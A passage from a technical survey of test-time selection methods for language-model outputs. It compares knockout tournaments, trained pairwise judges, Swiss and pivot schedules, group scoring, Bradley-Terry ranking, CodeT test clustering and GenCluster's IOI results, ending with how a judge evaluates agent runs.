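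Mixing the models helped more as the pool grew. In theory, this could be because a mixture can meet the knockout's assumption on more problems than either model alone. Suppose one model solves a problem 20% of the time (p = 0.2) and judges it with q = 0.7, while the other never solves it and judges by guessing (q = 0.5). On a second problem, the roles are reversed. Each model alone meets the assumption on only one of the problems, while an equal mixture meets it on both, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.6.

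With the same number of candidates, the knockout beat majority vote in every setting except the one that used Llama alone. The knockout used extra calls to judge the candidates, but it kept its advantage even when majority vote used more calls in total. The mixed knockout was more accurate with eight candidates (36 calls) than majority vote with 64. For QwQ-32B, a knockout among four candidates (10 calls) beat a vote among 16. Comparing by number of calls still favours the knockout somewhat, since the model has to read two full solutions for each judgment.

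The league performed about as well as the knockout. In the mixed setting, it raised accuracy from 45% to 53% with 16 candidates. Chen and colleagues compared every pair of candidates four times, which took 480 judgments, whereas a knockout of that size takes 60. Many of these judgments were unnecessary, because accuracy stopped rising once each candidate had met four or five opponents.

Repeating the same comparison also made almost no difference once K was large enough to cover both orders of the candidates and, in the mixed setting, both models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the judge's temperature of 0.1, at which repeated judgments rarely differ. Asking the judge to reason before choosing did help, especially in larger pools.

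The experiments ran each combination of model and benchmark only once, and the paper reports no error bars. Results for smaller pools are averages over separate parts of the bracket, but the result for the largest pool comes from a single tournament. Differences of a point or two could therefore easily be due to chance.

### Knowledge questions and the limit below 100%

On MMLU-Pro, the gains from the knockout depended on the subject. Engineering answers improved with Llama, Qwen and the mixture, while in philosophy Llama gained more than the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that a judge can compare the steps of two engineering solutions, whereas the answer to a philosophy question often depends on a fact. If the model doesn't know the fact, q may be close to one half or below it. This fits Roytburg and colleagues' finding that a judge performed at chance on questions it had answered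 wrongly. But each subject had only 100 questions, so the contrast between the two subjects is weak evidence.

Accuracy stayed far below 100% because the guarantees apply to one problem at a time. On some problems the model never writes a correct answer, and on others the judge usually picks a wrong answer over a correct one. Suppose the model solves each problem in a benchmark in at least some of its samples, but q is 0.8 on 60% of the problems and 0.4 on the rest, for an average of 0.64. As the pool grows, the knockout's accuracy approaches 100% on the problems where q is 0.8 and zero on the others, so overall accuracy approaches 60%.

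Chen and colleagues checked this explanation on GPQA. They estimated p and q for each question from one tournament, then ran new tournaments on the questions that had mixed pools and an estimated q above one half. Accuracy on these questions rose from 55% to 80% as the pool grew. It came closer to 100% when they kept only questions with an estimated q above 0.6 or 0.7. A developer can't apply this filter to new prompts, because estimating q requires knowing which candidates are correct.

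A knockout doesn't need a fixed pool size. The winner among four candidates can meet the winner among another four, which amounts to a knockout among eight, and the pipeline can keep adding groups until the user wants an answer. A knockout can also select the result of each step in a longer task. If a model gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time, it gets all ten right only 11% of the time. Raising accuracy on each step to 99% would raise that to 90%, and Chen and colleagues show that the N and K this requires grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The knockout's assumption must hold for each step separately.

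### PairJudge RM

A developer can also train a judge for knockouts. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) built one for mathematics in *PairJudge RM*. PairJudge RM reads two solutions, writes out a check of both and marks each correct or incorrect. A candidate marked correct beats one marked incorrect. If both are marked correct, one advances at random, and if both are marked incorrect, both are eliminated. The published algorithm has no rule for a final that eliminates both candidates, so a pipeline needs a fallback, such as majority vote.

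Before the first round, the pipeline groups candidates with the same final answer into teams. It never compares members of the same team, and it ends the tournament when only one team is left. This works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same, but it avoids comparisons that can't change the final answer.

The training data came from knockouts as well. Liu and colleagues started with 860,000 mathematics problems and removed multiple-choice questions, proofs and badly formatted items, which left about 426,000. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 24 solutions to each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then judged 343,000 tournaments, one for each problem with both right and wrong solutions, in 2.2 million comparisons, or about six per tournament. An ordinary knockout among 24 candidates takes 23. Gemini marked both solutions correctly in 1.3 million comparisons, and 432,000 of these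 also followed the required format. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the text of those 432,000 judgments.

They compared the result with eight reward models. One of these also reads candidates in pairs but was trained to score them without written reasoning. The table shows accuracy with 64 candidates per problem. The reward-model column gives the highest accuracy among the eight in each row.

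| Benchmark | Generating model | Single sample | Best reward model | Majority vote | PairJudge RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0% | 56.2% | 58.8% | **65.6%** |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% | **80.4%** |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-70B | 59.2% | 67.6% | 73.6% | **77.4%** |
| Olympiad Bench | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 20.1% | 23.3% | **25.5%** |
| Olympiad Bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 41.0% | 39.9% | **41.2%** |
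| Olympiad Bench | Llama-3.1-70B | 25.9% | 32.4% | 36.7% | **37.8%** |

Averaged over pools of 16, 32 and 64, PairJudge RM beat majority vote by 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 1.1 points on Olympiad Bench. Majority vote was ahead in two of the 18 comparisons, both on Olympiad Bench, although Liu and colleagues write that PairJudge RM beat it consistently. The gains over reward models were largest on medium and hard problems. With Llama-3.1-70B's answers to MATH-500, PairJudge RM chose correctly on 89% of the second-hardest quarter of problems, and two of the reward models on 62% each. On the hardest quarter, PairJudge RM reached 22% and the same two reward models 7% and 14%.

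These comparisons mix the effect of pairwise judging with that of the training data. Liu and colleagues therefore trained two more judges on the same problems with the same computing budget, one that checks solutions in pairs and one that checks them one at a time. On solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, the pairwise judge marked 70.4% correctly on MATH-500 and 64.2% on Olympiad Bench, while the other judge marked 67.7% and 56.9% correctly. The pairwise judge had an advantage because the two solutions in each pair always had different answers, so it could infer that at most one was right.

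The difference almost disappeared when the judges were used to select answers. With 64 candidates on MATH-500, the pairwise judge reached 79.2%, and the single-solution judge reached 78.6% with a majority vote among the candidates it did not reject. That is a difference of three problems in 500, so much of PairJudge RM's lead over the reward models may come from its training data and written checks rather than from comparing candidates in pairs.

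### Several judges for each match

A pipeline can judge each match using several different questions instead of repeating one. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses five prompts. For mathematics, they cover calculation mistakes, domain knowledge, edge cases, units and overall quality. Each prompt can produce a vote for either solution or neither, and the solution with more votes advances. The pipeline runs every prompt with the solutions in both orders and assigns that prompt's vote at random if the two verdicts disagree.

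In one match, the problem was to count the ways to arrange seven numbers around a circle. One solution ignored rotations and so got 8, while the other got the correct answer, 56. The correct solution won with four of the prompts and tied with the one about units.

Guan and Du tested the method with eight candidates per problem. The table gives accuracy when GPT-5.2 generates the candidates and the smaller GPT-5-mini judges them. AIME is a mathematics competition like HMMT, HLE is a subset of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, and the chess task asks for a legal move. In "Separate approvals", the judge uses the same five aspects but approves or rejects each candidate individually.

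| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Reward model | 68.0% | 30.1% | 11.7% | 58.3% |
| Separate approvals on five aspects | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Knockout, one general judgment | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.3% | 59.3% |
| Knockout, five general judgments | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Knockout, vote on five aspects | **82.7%** | **39.8%** | **15.0%** | **70.0%** |

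Five general judgments did only slightly better than a single one, as expected if they share the same errors. A knockout with general judgments also did worse than separate approvals on all four tasks, so comparing candidates side by side did not help on its own here. Prompt wording may explain part of these results. The aspect prompts include an instruction to think out loud, and if the general prompt lacked one, the judge may have reasoned less.

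Across three generating models and five tasks, the aspect-wise knockout had the best result in 14 of 15 combinations. Guan and Du calculated confidence intervals for ten of its leads over separate approvals, and seven excluded zero. The interval for HMMT with GPT-5.2 included zero. Accuracy on that combination ranged from 36.6% to 40.9% over five random brackets and averaged 38.1%, which is about one more problem out of 93 than separate approvals got right.

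The aspects also let a user change what counts as a good answer. When Guan and Du added a prompt that favoured concise solutions and gave it three votes, the chosen AIME solutions became 13% shorter for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% shorter for GPT-5.2. Accuracy on AIME and HMMT fell by at most three problems in any setting.

The knockout takes more computation than separate approvals. Eight candidates take seven matches, which comes to 70 judgments with five aspects and two orders, compared with 40 approvals. Each judgment also covers two solutions, so the total input can be up to about four times as long. The approvals can all run at once, while the knockout's three rounds must run one after another.

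Most of the remaining mathematics errors came from problems where no candidate was correct, so no selector could have avoided them. With 16 candidates from GPT-5.2, this happened on 57% of HMMT problems, while the knockout missed an available correct candidate on only 1.1%. On HLE, it missed one on 12.7% of questions. Guan and Du traced such misses to close votes that went the wrong way and to early matches against strong opponents.

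A league avoids early elimination, and it did noticeably better on the chess task. Guan and Du matched every GPT-5.2 candidate against every other and returned the one with the most wins. The league reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for the knockout and 57.3% for a single sample; an oracle would have reached 80.0%. The league recovered 81% of the gap between a single sample and the oracle, compared with 56% for the knockout, but it needed 28 matches per problem instead of seven.

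## Spending a limited number of comparisons

A full round robin compares every candidate with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool size. A knockout needs far fewer comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the only correct candidate. Several other schedules use more comparisons than a knockout but fewer than a round robin, and they eliminate no candidates.

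### Schedules for 16 candidates

The table shows how much judging each of five schedules requires, with one judgment per match. The judge reads two candidates in each call, or four when it scores them in groups. Calls within a stage can run at the same time, but each stage can start only after the previous one finishes.

| Schedule | Judge calls | Candidates read | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups of four, three rounds | 12 | 48 | 1 |
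| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| Swiss, with a budget of twice the pool | 32 | 64 | 4 or more |
| Pivot tournament, three pivots | 58 | 116 | 2 |
| Full round robin | 120 | 240 | 1 |

The differences grow quickly with pool size. With 64 candidates, the round robin takes 2,016 calls, the pivot tournament 250 and the Swiss schedule 128.

If a program can match final answers, the pipeline can also shrink the pool before comparing anything. *BOSS* (2026) keeps only the most frequent final answers and picks one short solution to represent each. Sixteen candidates with four different answers then need at most six comparisons. The method makes these comparisons with the tokens left in a fixed budget after sampling, and prioritizes answers that can still win given the results so far. If too few tokens remain for even one comparison, it returns the most common answer.

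### Turning results into a ranking

The simplest method ranks candidates by win rate, counting a tie as half a win. This is fair in a round robin, and fair on average when opponents are chosen at random. It is less fair when the schedule pairs leaders with each other, because the best candidates then face the hardest opponents.

A Bradley-Terry fit corrects for the strength of opponents. It gives each candidate a strength s and assumes, as preference reward models do, that candidate i beats candidate j with probability σ(sᵢ − sⱼ). The fit chooses the strengths that maximise the following sum over all matches:

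Σ log σ(s_winner − s_loser)

Suppose A beats B in three of four matches, B beats C in three of four, and D beats C in four of five. D has the highest win rate, 80%, against 75% for A. But the fit puts A's odds of beating B at 3 to 1, and B's odds of beating C at 3 to 1, which makes A's odds of beating C 9 to 1. D's odds of beating C are only 4 to 1. The fit therefore ranks A first and predicts that A would beat D 69% of the time, although the two never met.

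*OpenDeepThink* (2026) compares each candidate with four random others and fits strengths to the results. Strengths, like rewards, have no fixed zero point, so the method adds a small penalty on large strengths to select one solution. The penalty also matters in small pools because, without it, the best-fitting strength of an unbeaten candidate would be infinite.

Elo ratings, best known from chess, use the same model but change after every match:

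new rating = old rating + step × (result − expected result)

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

If two candidates both start at 1,500 and the step is 32, the winner moves to 1,516 and the loser to 1,484. The final ratings depend on the order of the matches, because each change depends on the ratings at the time. This suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years, but a candidate answer never changes. A pipeline that has all the results should therefore fit the ratings to all of them at once.

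### Swiss pairing in V1

In a Swiss tournament, players meet opponents with similar records. Singh and colleagues built their method, V1, on this idea. The judge rates both candidates in a match from 1 to 10, and the higher rating wins. A clear win counts for more than a narrow one, because each match has the weight

w = max(|difference in ratings| / 9, 0.1)

A candidate's score is its weighted win rate, Σwv / Σw, where v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

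In the first phase, V1 compares every candidate with at least two opponents. It starts with random pairs, then matches candidates that still have too few opponents with those closest in score. In the second phase, V1 sorts the candidates by score before each round. Starting from the top, it pairs each one with the closest-scoring free candidate among the next eight places. It repeats this until it has used up the budget.

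The ratings below are invented. Four programs play two rounds in the first phase and one in the second.

| Round | Match | Ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B | 9–4 | 0.56 |
| 1 | C–D | 8–7 | 0.11 |
| 2 | A–C | 6–9 | 0.33 |
| 2 | B–D | 3–8 | 0.56 |
| 3 | C–D | 6–9 | 0.33 |
| 3 | A–B | 9–5 | 0.44 |

After two rounds, A and D both have one win and one loss, but D's score is 0.83 and A's is 0.63 because D's loss was narrower. C leads with 1.00 and B is last with 0. C meets D again in the third round, since the published pseudocode pairs answers by the smallest difference in scores and uses new opponents only to break ties. D wins the rematch clearly. The final scores are 0.89 for D, 0.75 for A, 0.57 for C and 0 for B. By plain win rate, A, C and D would have tied with two wins out of three.

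The weighting formula can't separate two unbeaten candidates, because each scores 1.00 whether its wins were wide or narrow.

For 16 candidates per problem, these are V1's gains over scoring each candidate once, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The gains were largest on hard problems. On LiveCodeBench v6, 48 comparisons raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on hard problems from 40.2% to 63.9%, and on medium problems by 15.4 points. On easy problems, single samples were already right 99.3% of the time.

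The table compares equal pools of answers, although V1 used up to three times as many judge calls as the scoring method. V1 also led when both methods used the same number of calls. With 64 calls, for example, it led by about 12 points on average for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming. However, the scoring method never rated a candidate twice.

Buvanesh and colleagues allowed repeated scoring. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B pools of 128 candidates and limited judging to the equivalent of three rounds of scoring each candidate separately. On LiveCodeBench v6, V1 and repeated scoring reached similar peak accuracy. Much of V1's reported lead on programming may therefore come from judging each candidate more often.

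### The pivot tournament

Kwok and colleagues spend most of their comparisons on matches that involve a few leading candidates, which they call pivots. The method has four steps:

1. The pipeline arranges the N candidates in a random ring, and the judge compares each one with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a fixed preference for either position cancels out on average.
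2. The k candidates with the best average results become the pivots.
3. The judge compares every other candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. The pipeline returns the candidate with the best average over all its matches.

The number of comparisons is

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

For 16 candidates and three pivots, this is 16 + 39 + 3 = 58 comparisons. The published algorithm skips pairs already compared in the ring, so it makes between 52 and 54.

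The pipeline rescales the judge's expected scores to run from 0 to 1, then credits each candidate in a match with a partial win of σ(own score − opponent's score). If two candidates score 0.80 and 0.60, the first gets 0.55 of a win and the second gets 0.45. Even the widest possible margin gives the winner 0.73 and the loser 0.27, so a single loss never sets a candidate back much.

Averaging corrects for the pivots' larger number of matches but not for the strength of their opponents. A pivot meets the whole pool, while the other candidates mostly meet pivots. Suppose twelve candidates have a score of 0.5, three have 0.9 and one has 1.0. If the best candidate is between two of the 0.9s in the ring, it averages 0.525 after the first step, and the three 0.9s all average higher and become the pivots. The best candidate then beats all three, but its average stays at 0.525 while each pivot averages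 0.577, so a pivot wins the tournament. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same matches would rank the best candidate first.

This flaw seems to do little harm in practice. Kwok and colleagues drew 20 runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench V2 and compared schedules. The middle column gives the total number of pairs judged across the benchmark.

| Schedule | Pairs judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
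| Single run | – | 52.6% |
| V1, budget of N | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| V1, budget of 3N | 4,200 | 65.6% |
| V1, budget of 7N | 9,800 | 65.5% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Full round robin | 13,111 | 67.4% |

With its smallest budget, V1 achieves 81% of the round robin's gain using about a ninth of the comparisons. The differences among the other schedules are tiny, since one task is worth 1.1 points. At similar numbers of comparisons, three pivots beat V1 by about half a task, and nine pivots beat it by less than two tasks. These results are a good reason to use a schedule with few comparisons, but only weak evidence for preferring pivots to Swiss pairing.

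Kwok and colleagues used much smaller pools in their main tests. On Terminal-Bench V2, choosing among five runs recovered 38% of the gap to an oracle, which would have reached 92.1%. That gain is equivalent to three tasks out of a possible eight. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing among three runs recovered 25% of the gap to an oracle, which would have reached 84.4%. With other pools of five, selection raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3% on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in a simulated medical-records system. Selection among Claude Opus 4.6 runs reached 79.4% on Terminal-Bench V2, compared with the model's official single-run result of 74.7% with the same agent software.

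These gains are better evidence about the judge than about the schedule. Three candidates form only three pairs, and five form only ten. On SWE-bench Verified, which had three candidates, the ring already covered every pair, so the pivots added no new ones.

Counting pairs also understates the number of judge calls, because the judge evaluated each pair eight times on each of three criteria, or 24 times. At that rate, three candidates take 72 calls, and 58 comparisons among 16 candidates would take 1,392.

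### Scoring random groups of four

SCORPIO, which Buvanesh and colleagues propose, shuffles the pool, splits it into groups of four and asks the judge to rate all four candidates in a group from 1 to 10. It repeats this for M rounds, using new random groups instead of a bracket or pivots, then returns the candidate with the highest average rating. This takes MN/4 calls for N candidates, so three rounds with 128 candidates take 96 calls.

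One HMMT problem shows how the other candidates in a group can help. The task is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The equations allow both 576 and 1/576, but many solutions assume that all three numbers are greater than 1 and find only 576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 candidates, 45 gave the correct answer and 67 gave 576, so majority vote fails. When the model judged one of the wrong solutions on its own, it gave it a 10 in 19 of 20 evaluations. In random groups of four, the same solution got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 evaluations. In one of these groups, the judge noted that the answers differed, checked the smaller one and found the faulty assumption.

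Larger groups are more likely to contain a correct solution. For this problem, a wrong candidate would meet a correct one 35% of the time in a pair, 73% in a group of four and 96% in a group of eight. But groups of eight led to more systematic errors on LiveCodeBench v6, possibly because comparing so many programs at once is harder.

Each model judged its own 128 candidates, and Buvanesh and colleagues measured the total cost of generating and judging in dollars. The results depended on the task:

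- On HMMT and on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles, SCORPIO's peak accuracy was 2 to 7 points above that of the better of V1 and separate scoring. It matched the better method's peak at 17% to 41% lower cost.
- On LiveCodeBench v6, all three methods reached similar peak accuracy. With GPT-OSS-20B, SCORPIO got there at 18% lower cost.
- Against the pivot tournament, tested only with GPT-OSS-20B, SCORPIO's peak was 8 points higher on HMMT. On LiveCodeBench v6, it reached the same accuracy for about two-thirds of the cost.

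The pivot tournament ran with one criterion and at most two evaluations per pair, far fewer than in Kwok and colleagues' tests. Using several criteria might improve its result but would also require more computation.

A good enough scorer can make comparisons between candidates unnecessary. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested a specialised scorer that grades each proof separately. Selecting by these grades beat both a knockout and a full round robin at every pool size tested, though both tournaments still did better than an average sample.

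### Why more judging stops helping

Buvanesh and colleagues split ranking error into squared bias, e², and variance, e(1 − e), where e is again the chance that the judging procedure misranks a particular pair. This split shows why extra rounds of scoring stop helping.

Two invented pairs each contain one correct and one wrong candidate. In the first pair, the wrong candidate always gets an 8, while the correct one gets a 10 half the time and a 7 otherwise, so the judge misranks the pair 50% of the time. In the second pair, the wrong candidate always gets a 9, while the correct one gets a 10 in 5% of evaluations and a 6 in the rest, so the judge misranks the pair 95% of the time. The table shows the effect of averaging the ratings from several rounds.

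| Rounds averaged | First pair misranked | Second pair misranked | Average squared bias | Average variance | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 0.576 | 0.149 | 0.725 |
| 9 | 25% | 100% | 0.532 | 0.095 | 0.627 |
| Very many | 0% | 100% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

Averaging fixes the first pair because the correct candidate has the higher average rating, 8.5 against 8. It makes the second pair slightly worse because the wrong candidate has the higher average in that pair. The variance disappears, while the squared bias falls a little and then stays at 0.5.

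With SCORPIO, going from 10 to 20 rounds cut the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. This explains why accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128, even with SCORPIO. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, judged eight of its own runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, accuracy also stopped rising, about 9 points below pass@8.

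Changing the judge can reduce the bias. Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge Qwen3.5-4B's candidates. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 75.0% on HMMT and 71.6% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 67.6% and 57.0% with self-judging. Part of this gain comes from using a more capable judge, since accuracy also improved when the judge was Qwen3.5-9B, which is from the same family as the generator.

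Even equally biased judges can make different mistakes. On LiveCodeBench v6, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B had almost the same squared bias, but in 13.9% of cases one ranked the pair of answers correctly and the other did not. Combining two such judges might remove errors that would remain after repeating the comparison with either one alone.

### Similar or random opponents

Singh and colleagues argue for pairing candidates with similar scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, a match that one side wins with probability p provides information p(1 − p) about the difference in strength. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time, so an even match is almost three times as informative. In their test with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench v6, V1 reached 76.3% with 16 candidates and 48 comparisons, while random pairing reached 72.5%, a difference of five problems out of 131.

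Buvanesh and colleagues found little or no advantage with the same model and benchmark. They limited SCORPIO to groups of two, so that both methods compared pairs and differed mainly in how they chose them. Variance fell faster with random pairs, probably because judges are less consistent when candidates are similar. Bias was lower with V1 on LiveCodeBench v6 and with random pairing on HMMT. At higher budgets, random pairing had a similar or lower total ranking error on both benchmarks.

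The two results are compatible because ranking error counts every pair of a correct and a wrong candidate, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking, while selection accuracy depends only on the winner. V1 could therefore find the best candidate more often and still order the rest less well. The budgets also differed. With 48 comparisons among 16 candidates, each candidate has only six matches, so the choice of opponent matters more than it does after many rounds.

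The argument from information also holds only if each verdict is new evidence. If the judge repeats its errors when it sees the same pair again, as in theoretical work that Guan and Du cite, comparing two similar candidates a second time adds no evidence.

V1 also uses many of its calls on candidates that are unlikely to win. Every Swiss round compares the lowest-ranked candidates with one another, and the results rarely affect the final choice. The pivot tournament avoids most of this waste by starting with random opponents and then concentrating on the leaders.

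Random groups are easier to start with because they need no sorting between rounds and all the calls can run at once. Matching similar candidates is more likely to help when each candidate can have only a few matches, and it is best limited to candidates near the top.

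## Selecting among programs, agent runs and open-ended proposals

A pipeline can run candidate programs before returning one, which provides more evidence for the choice than is available for most other kinds of answers. Agent runs and research proposals are harder to check, so choosing among them depends more on a judge's opinion.

### Running tests and discarding failures

The simplest selector for programs runs every candidate on the available tests and discards those that fail. Often several programs pass, and sometimes none does, so the pipeline needs a rule for each case. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) returned the passing program with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. If no program passed, they applied the same rule to all the candidates.

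They used this method to compare eight attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with one attempt by the 32-billion-parameter version. The smaller model came within half a point of the larger one on MBPP+ and beat it by 0.4 points on LiveCodeBench, 4.3 on HumanEval+ and 6.1 on BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use many software libraries. Stroebl and colleagues had shown that faulty tests can make it impossible for a smaller model to catch up this way, but the visible tests were good enough here. The two models also had almost the same pass@50 on every benchmark except LiveCodeBench. But the visible BigCodeBench tests came from the same suite as the final ones, so they were probably more useful than the examples a user would supply.

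The rule for empty results matters most on hard tasks. On 38.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, none of the 7B model's 50 programs passed the visible tests. Developers should also check the software that extracts code from each answer. For one Qwen3.6 model, fixing the extraction raised single-sample accuracy on BigCodeBench from 9.2% to 26.7% without changing the answers.

### Grouping programs that behave alike

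Many programs may pass the visible tests and still differ on other inputs. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) therefore ran the programs that passed on extra inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, because it only checks whether programs agree. AlphaCode then submitted up to ten programs, one from each of the largest groups. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaCode generated about 100,000 programs per problem and ranked among the top 54% of participants in programming contests. AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million and beat 85% of participants.

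CodeT, also from 2022, has the model write complete tests with expected outputs, some of which may be wrong. It then groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. In its basic form, it scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass.

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, so that the answer for [5, 5, 4] is 4. Six of nine programs are correct, and the other three treat repeated numbers as distinct and return 5. The model writes five tests, of which two contain no repeated numbers, one has the right answer for a list with repeats, and two have the wrong answer for such lists. Each correct program passes three tests, and each faulty one passes four. Counting passed tests would therefore choose a faulty program, but CodeT chooses a correct one because it scores the correct group 6 × 3 = 18 and the faulty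 group 3 × 4 = 12.

CodeT's advantage over counting depends on the model and task. With 50 programs per task on MBPP+, Galanti and colleagues found that CodeT was more accurate than counting by 6.1 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3.4 points for a 7B model and 0.8 points for a 32B model, though the last difference could be due to chance. On HumanEval+, they found no clear difference at any size.

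### Three ways to fail

A pipeline that relies on generated tests can fail because the pool contains no correct program, because the tests don't distinguish a correct program from a wrong one, or because the selection rule picks a wrong program even though the tests distinguish it from a correct one. Galanti and colleagues measured the loss from each cause with up to 500 programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

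They recorded which tests each program passed and failed. If a correct and a wrong program have the same pattern of results, no rule that uses only those results can tell them apart. They therefore calculated the accuracy of an ideal selector that always picks the best pattern in the pool but can't distinguish programs that share it. The difference in accuracy between CodeT and this ideal selector is the loss from the selection rule, and the remaining difference between the ideal selector and pass@500 is the loss from the tests. All figures in the table are percentages of tasks.

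| Benchmark | Solved with CodeT | Lost by the selection rule | Lost by the tests | No correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 57.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7 | 7.0 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

On BigCodeBench, better tests could recover up to 18.6 points, while a better rule with the same tests could recover at most 7.0. A real rule is unlikely to recover all 7.0 points, because the ideal selector uses the correct answers to decide which pattern to trust. On LiveCodeBench, most failures occurred because the model never wrote a correct program, so a better generator would help more than a better selector.

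Larger pools seem to have helped very little. In another experiment with 50 programs per task, the same model and CodeT reached 77.5%, 84.1%, 28.0% and 56.2% on the four benchmarks, about the same as or slightly better than with 500. Pass@N was 1 to 6 points higher with 500, but the extra correct programs evidently didn't lead to better selections. The two experiments used separate pools and may have covered different tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

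Using a larger model to write the tests didn't help much either. When the 32B model wrote them for the same 500 programs, CodeT's accuracy changed by 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. Galanti and colleagues suggest that the tests still didn't cover the cases where the programs differed.

The format of the tests can matter more. Three versions of Qwen3.6-27B produced usable tests for fewer than 3% of LiveCodeBench tasks when they had to write the tests as a single structured list, because they often reached the token limit before finishing it. A more compact format that preserved each completed test raised the share to between 51% and 98%.

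### GenCluster at the informatics olympiad

Samadi and colleagues built GenCluster, which replaces AlphaCode's ranking by group size with a tournament. They tested it on the problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The six problems are worth 100 points each and are divided into 39 subtasks in total. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

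The pipeline works through each subtask as follows:

1. GPT-OSS-120B writes 5,000 programs, and the pipeline discards any that don't compile.
2. The model writes 100 programs that generate random test inputs and 100 validators that check whether an input follows the problem's rules. The pipeline keeps an input if at least 75% of the validators accept it, and stops when it has 100 inputs.
3. The pipeline runs the candidates on these inputs and groups those with identical outputs. It removes any group that gives an empty output on an input, for example because of a crash.
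4. The program with the longest reasoning represents its group in a tournament. Each group plays ten matches against randomly chosen groups, and the pipeline ranks the groups by number of wins.
5. The pipeline submits one program from each group in ranked order, then returns to the top group for a second round. When a program earns full marks, it moves on to the next subtask.

The tournament is a partial round robin, much like Chen and colleagues' league. With 1,000 groups, it takes at most 10,000 comparisons, while a full round robin would take 499,500. Ten matches per group give only a rough ranking, since a group that wins half its matches on average has a standard error of 16 percentage points on its measured win rate. But the pipeline can submit programs from many groups, so a correct program only has to rank near the top. Playing more than ten matches brought little improvement.

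The best available program was in one of the top 50 groups for 35 of the 39 subtasks. Such a program might still not be submitted, because all the subtasks of a problem share a limit of 50 submissions. The pipeline starts with the last subtask, usually the hardest, and can use many of the submissions on it.

GenCluster scored 446.75 out of 600, which would have placed it 26th and earned a gold medal. The best silver medallist scored 436.72, and OpenAI's undisclosed system had scored 533.29. Samadi and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing submissions from the same number of candidates.

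| Selection method | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no groups | 277.36 |
| Random choice, no groups | 300.10 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Groups whose outputs agree most with the whole pool | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random representative | 406.49 |
| Tournament, ranked by average judge score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins (GenCluster) | **446.75** |

Ranking by group size did no better than choosing at random, probably because correct programs are rare on such hard problems and many wrong ones share the same mistake. Comparing the programs gave a score over 130 points higher than the best method based on agreement. The result for 5,000 candidates comes from a single run, so the difference between counting wins and averaging scores could easily be chance. The ten-point margin over the silver medallist is also small compared with the 40 points gained by changing the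 group representative.

GenCluster used the official grader's feedback to determine when to stop working on a subtask. A pipeline that has to return one program without feedback needs a more accurate ranking, and GenCluster's score doesn't show how well such a pipeline would do.

### What a judge reads in an agent run

An agent may issue dozens of commands before it finishes, so the judge has to find evidence of success in a long record. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave the judge the task and each step's visible messages, commands and outputs, but not the agent's private reasoning. If a record exceeded the token limit, they removed the middle and used three-quarters of the limit for the end. The limit was 48,000 tokens on TBLite, a set of 100 command-line tasks suited to smaller models, and 128,000 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

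The prompt tells the judge to consider every requirement in the task and to check the agent's claims of success against the log. The judge writes a short analysis and scores the run from 0 to 1.

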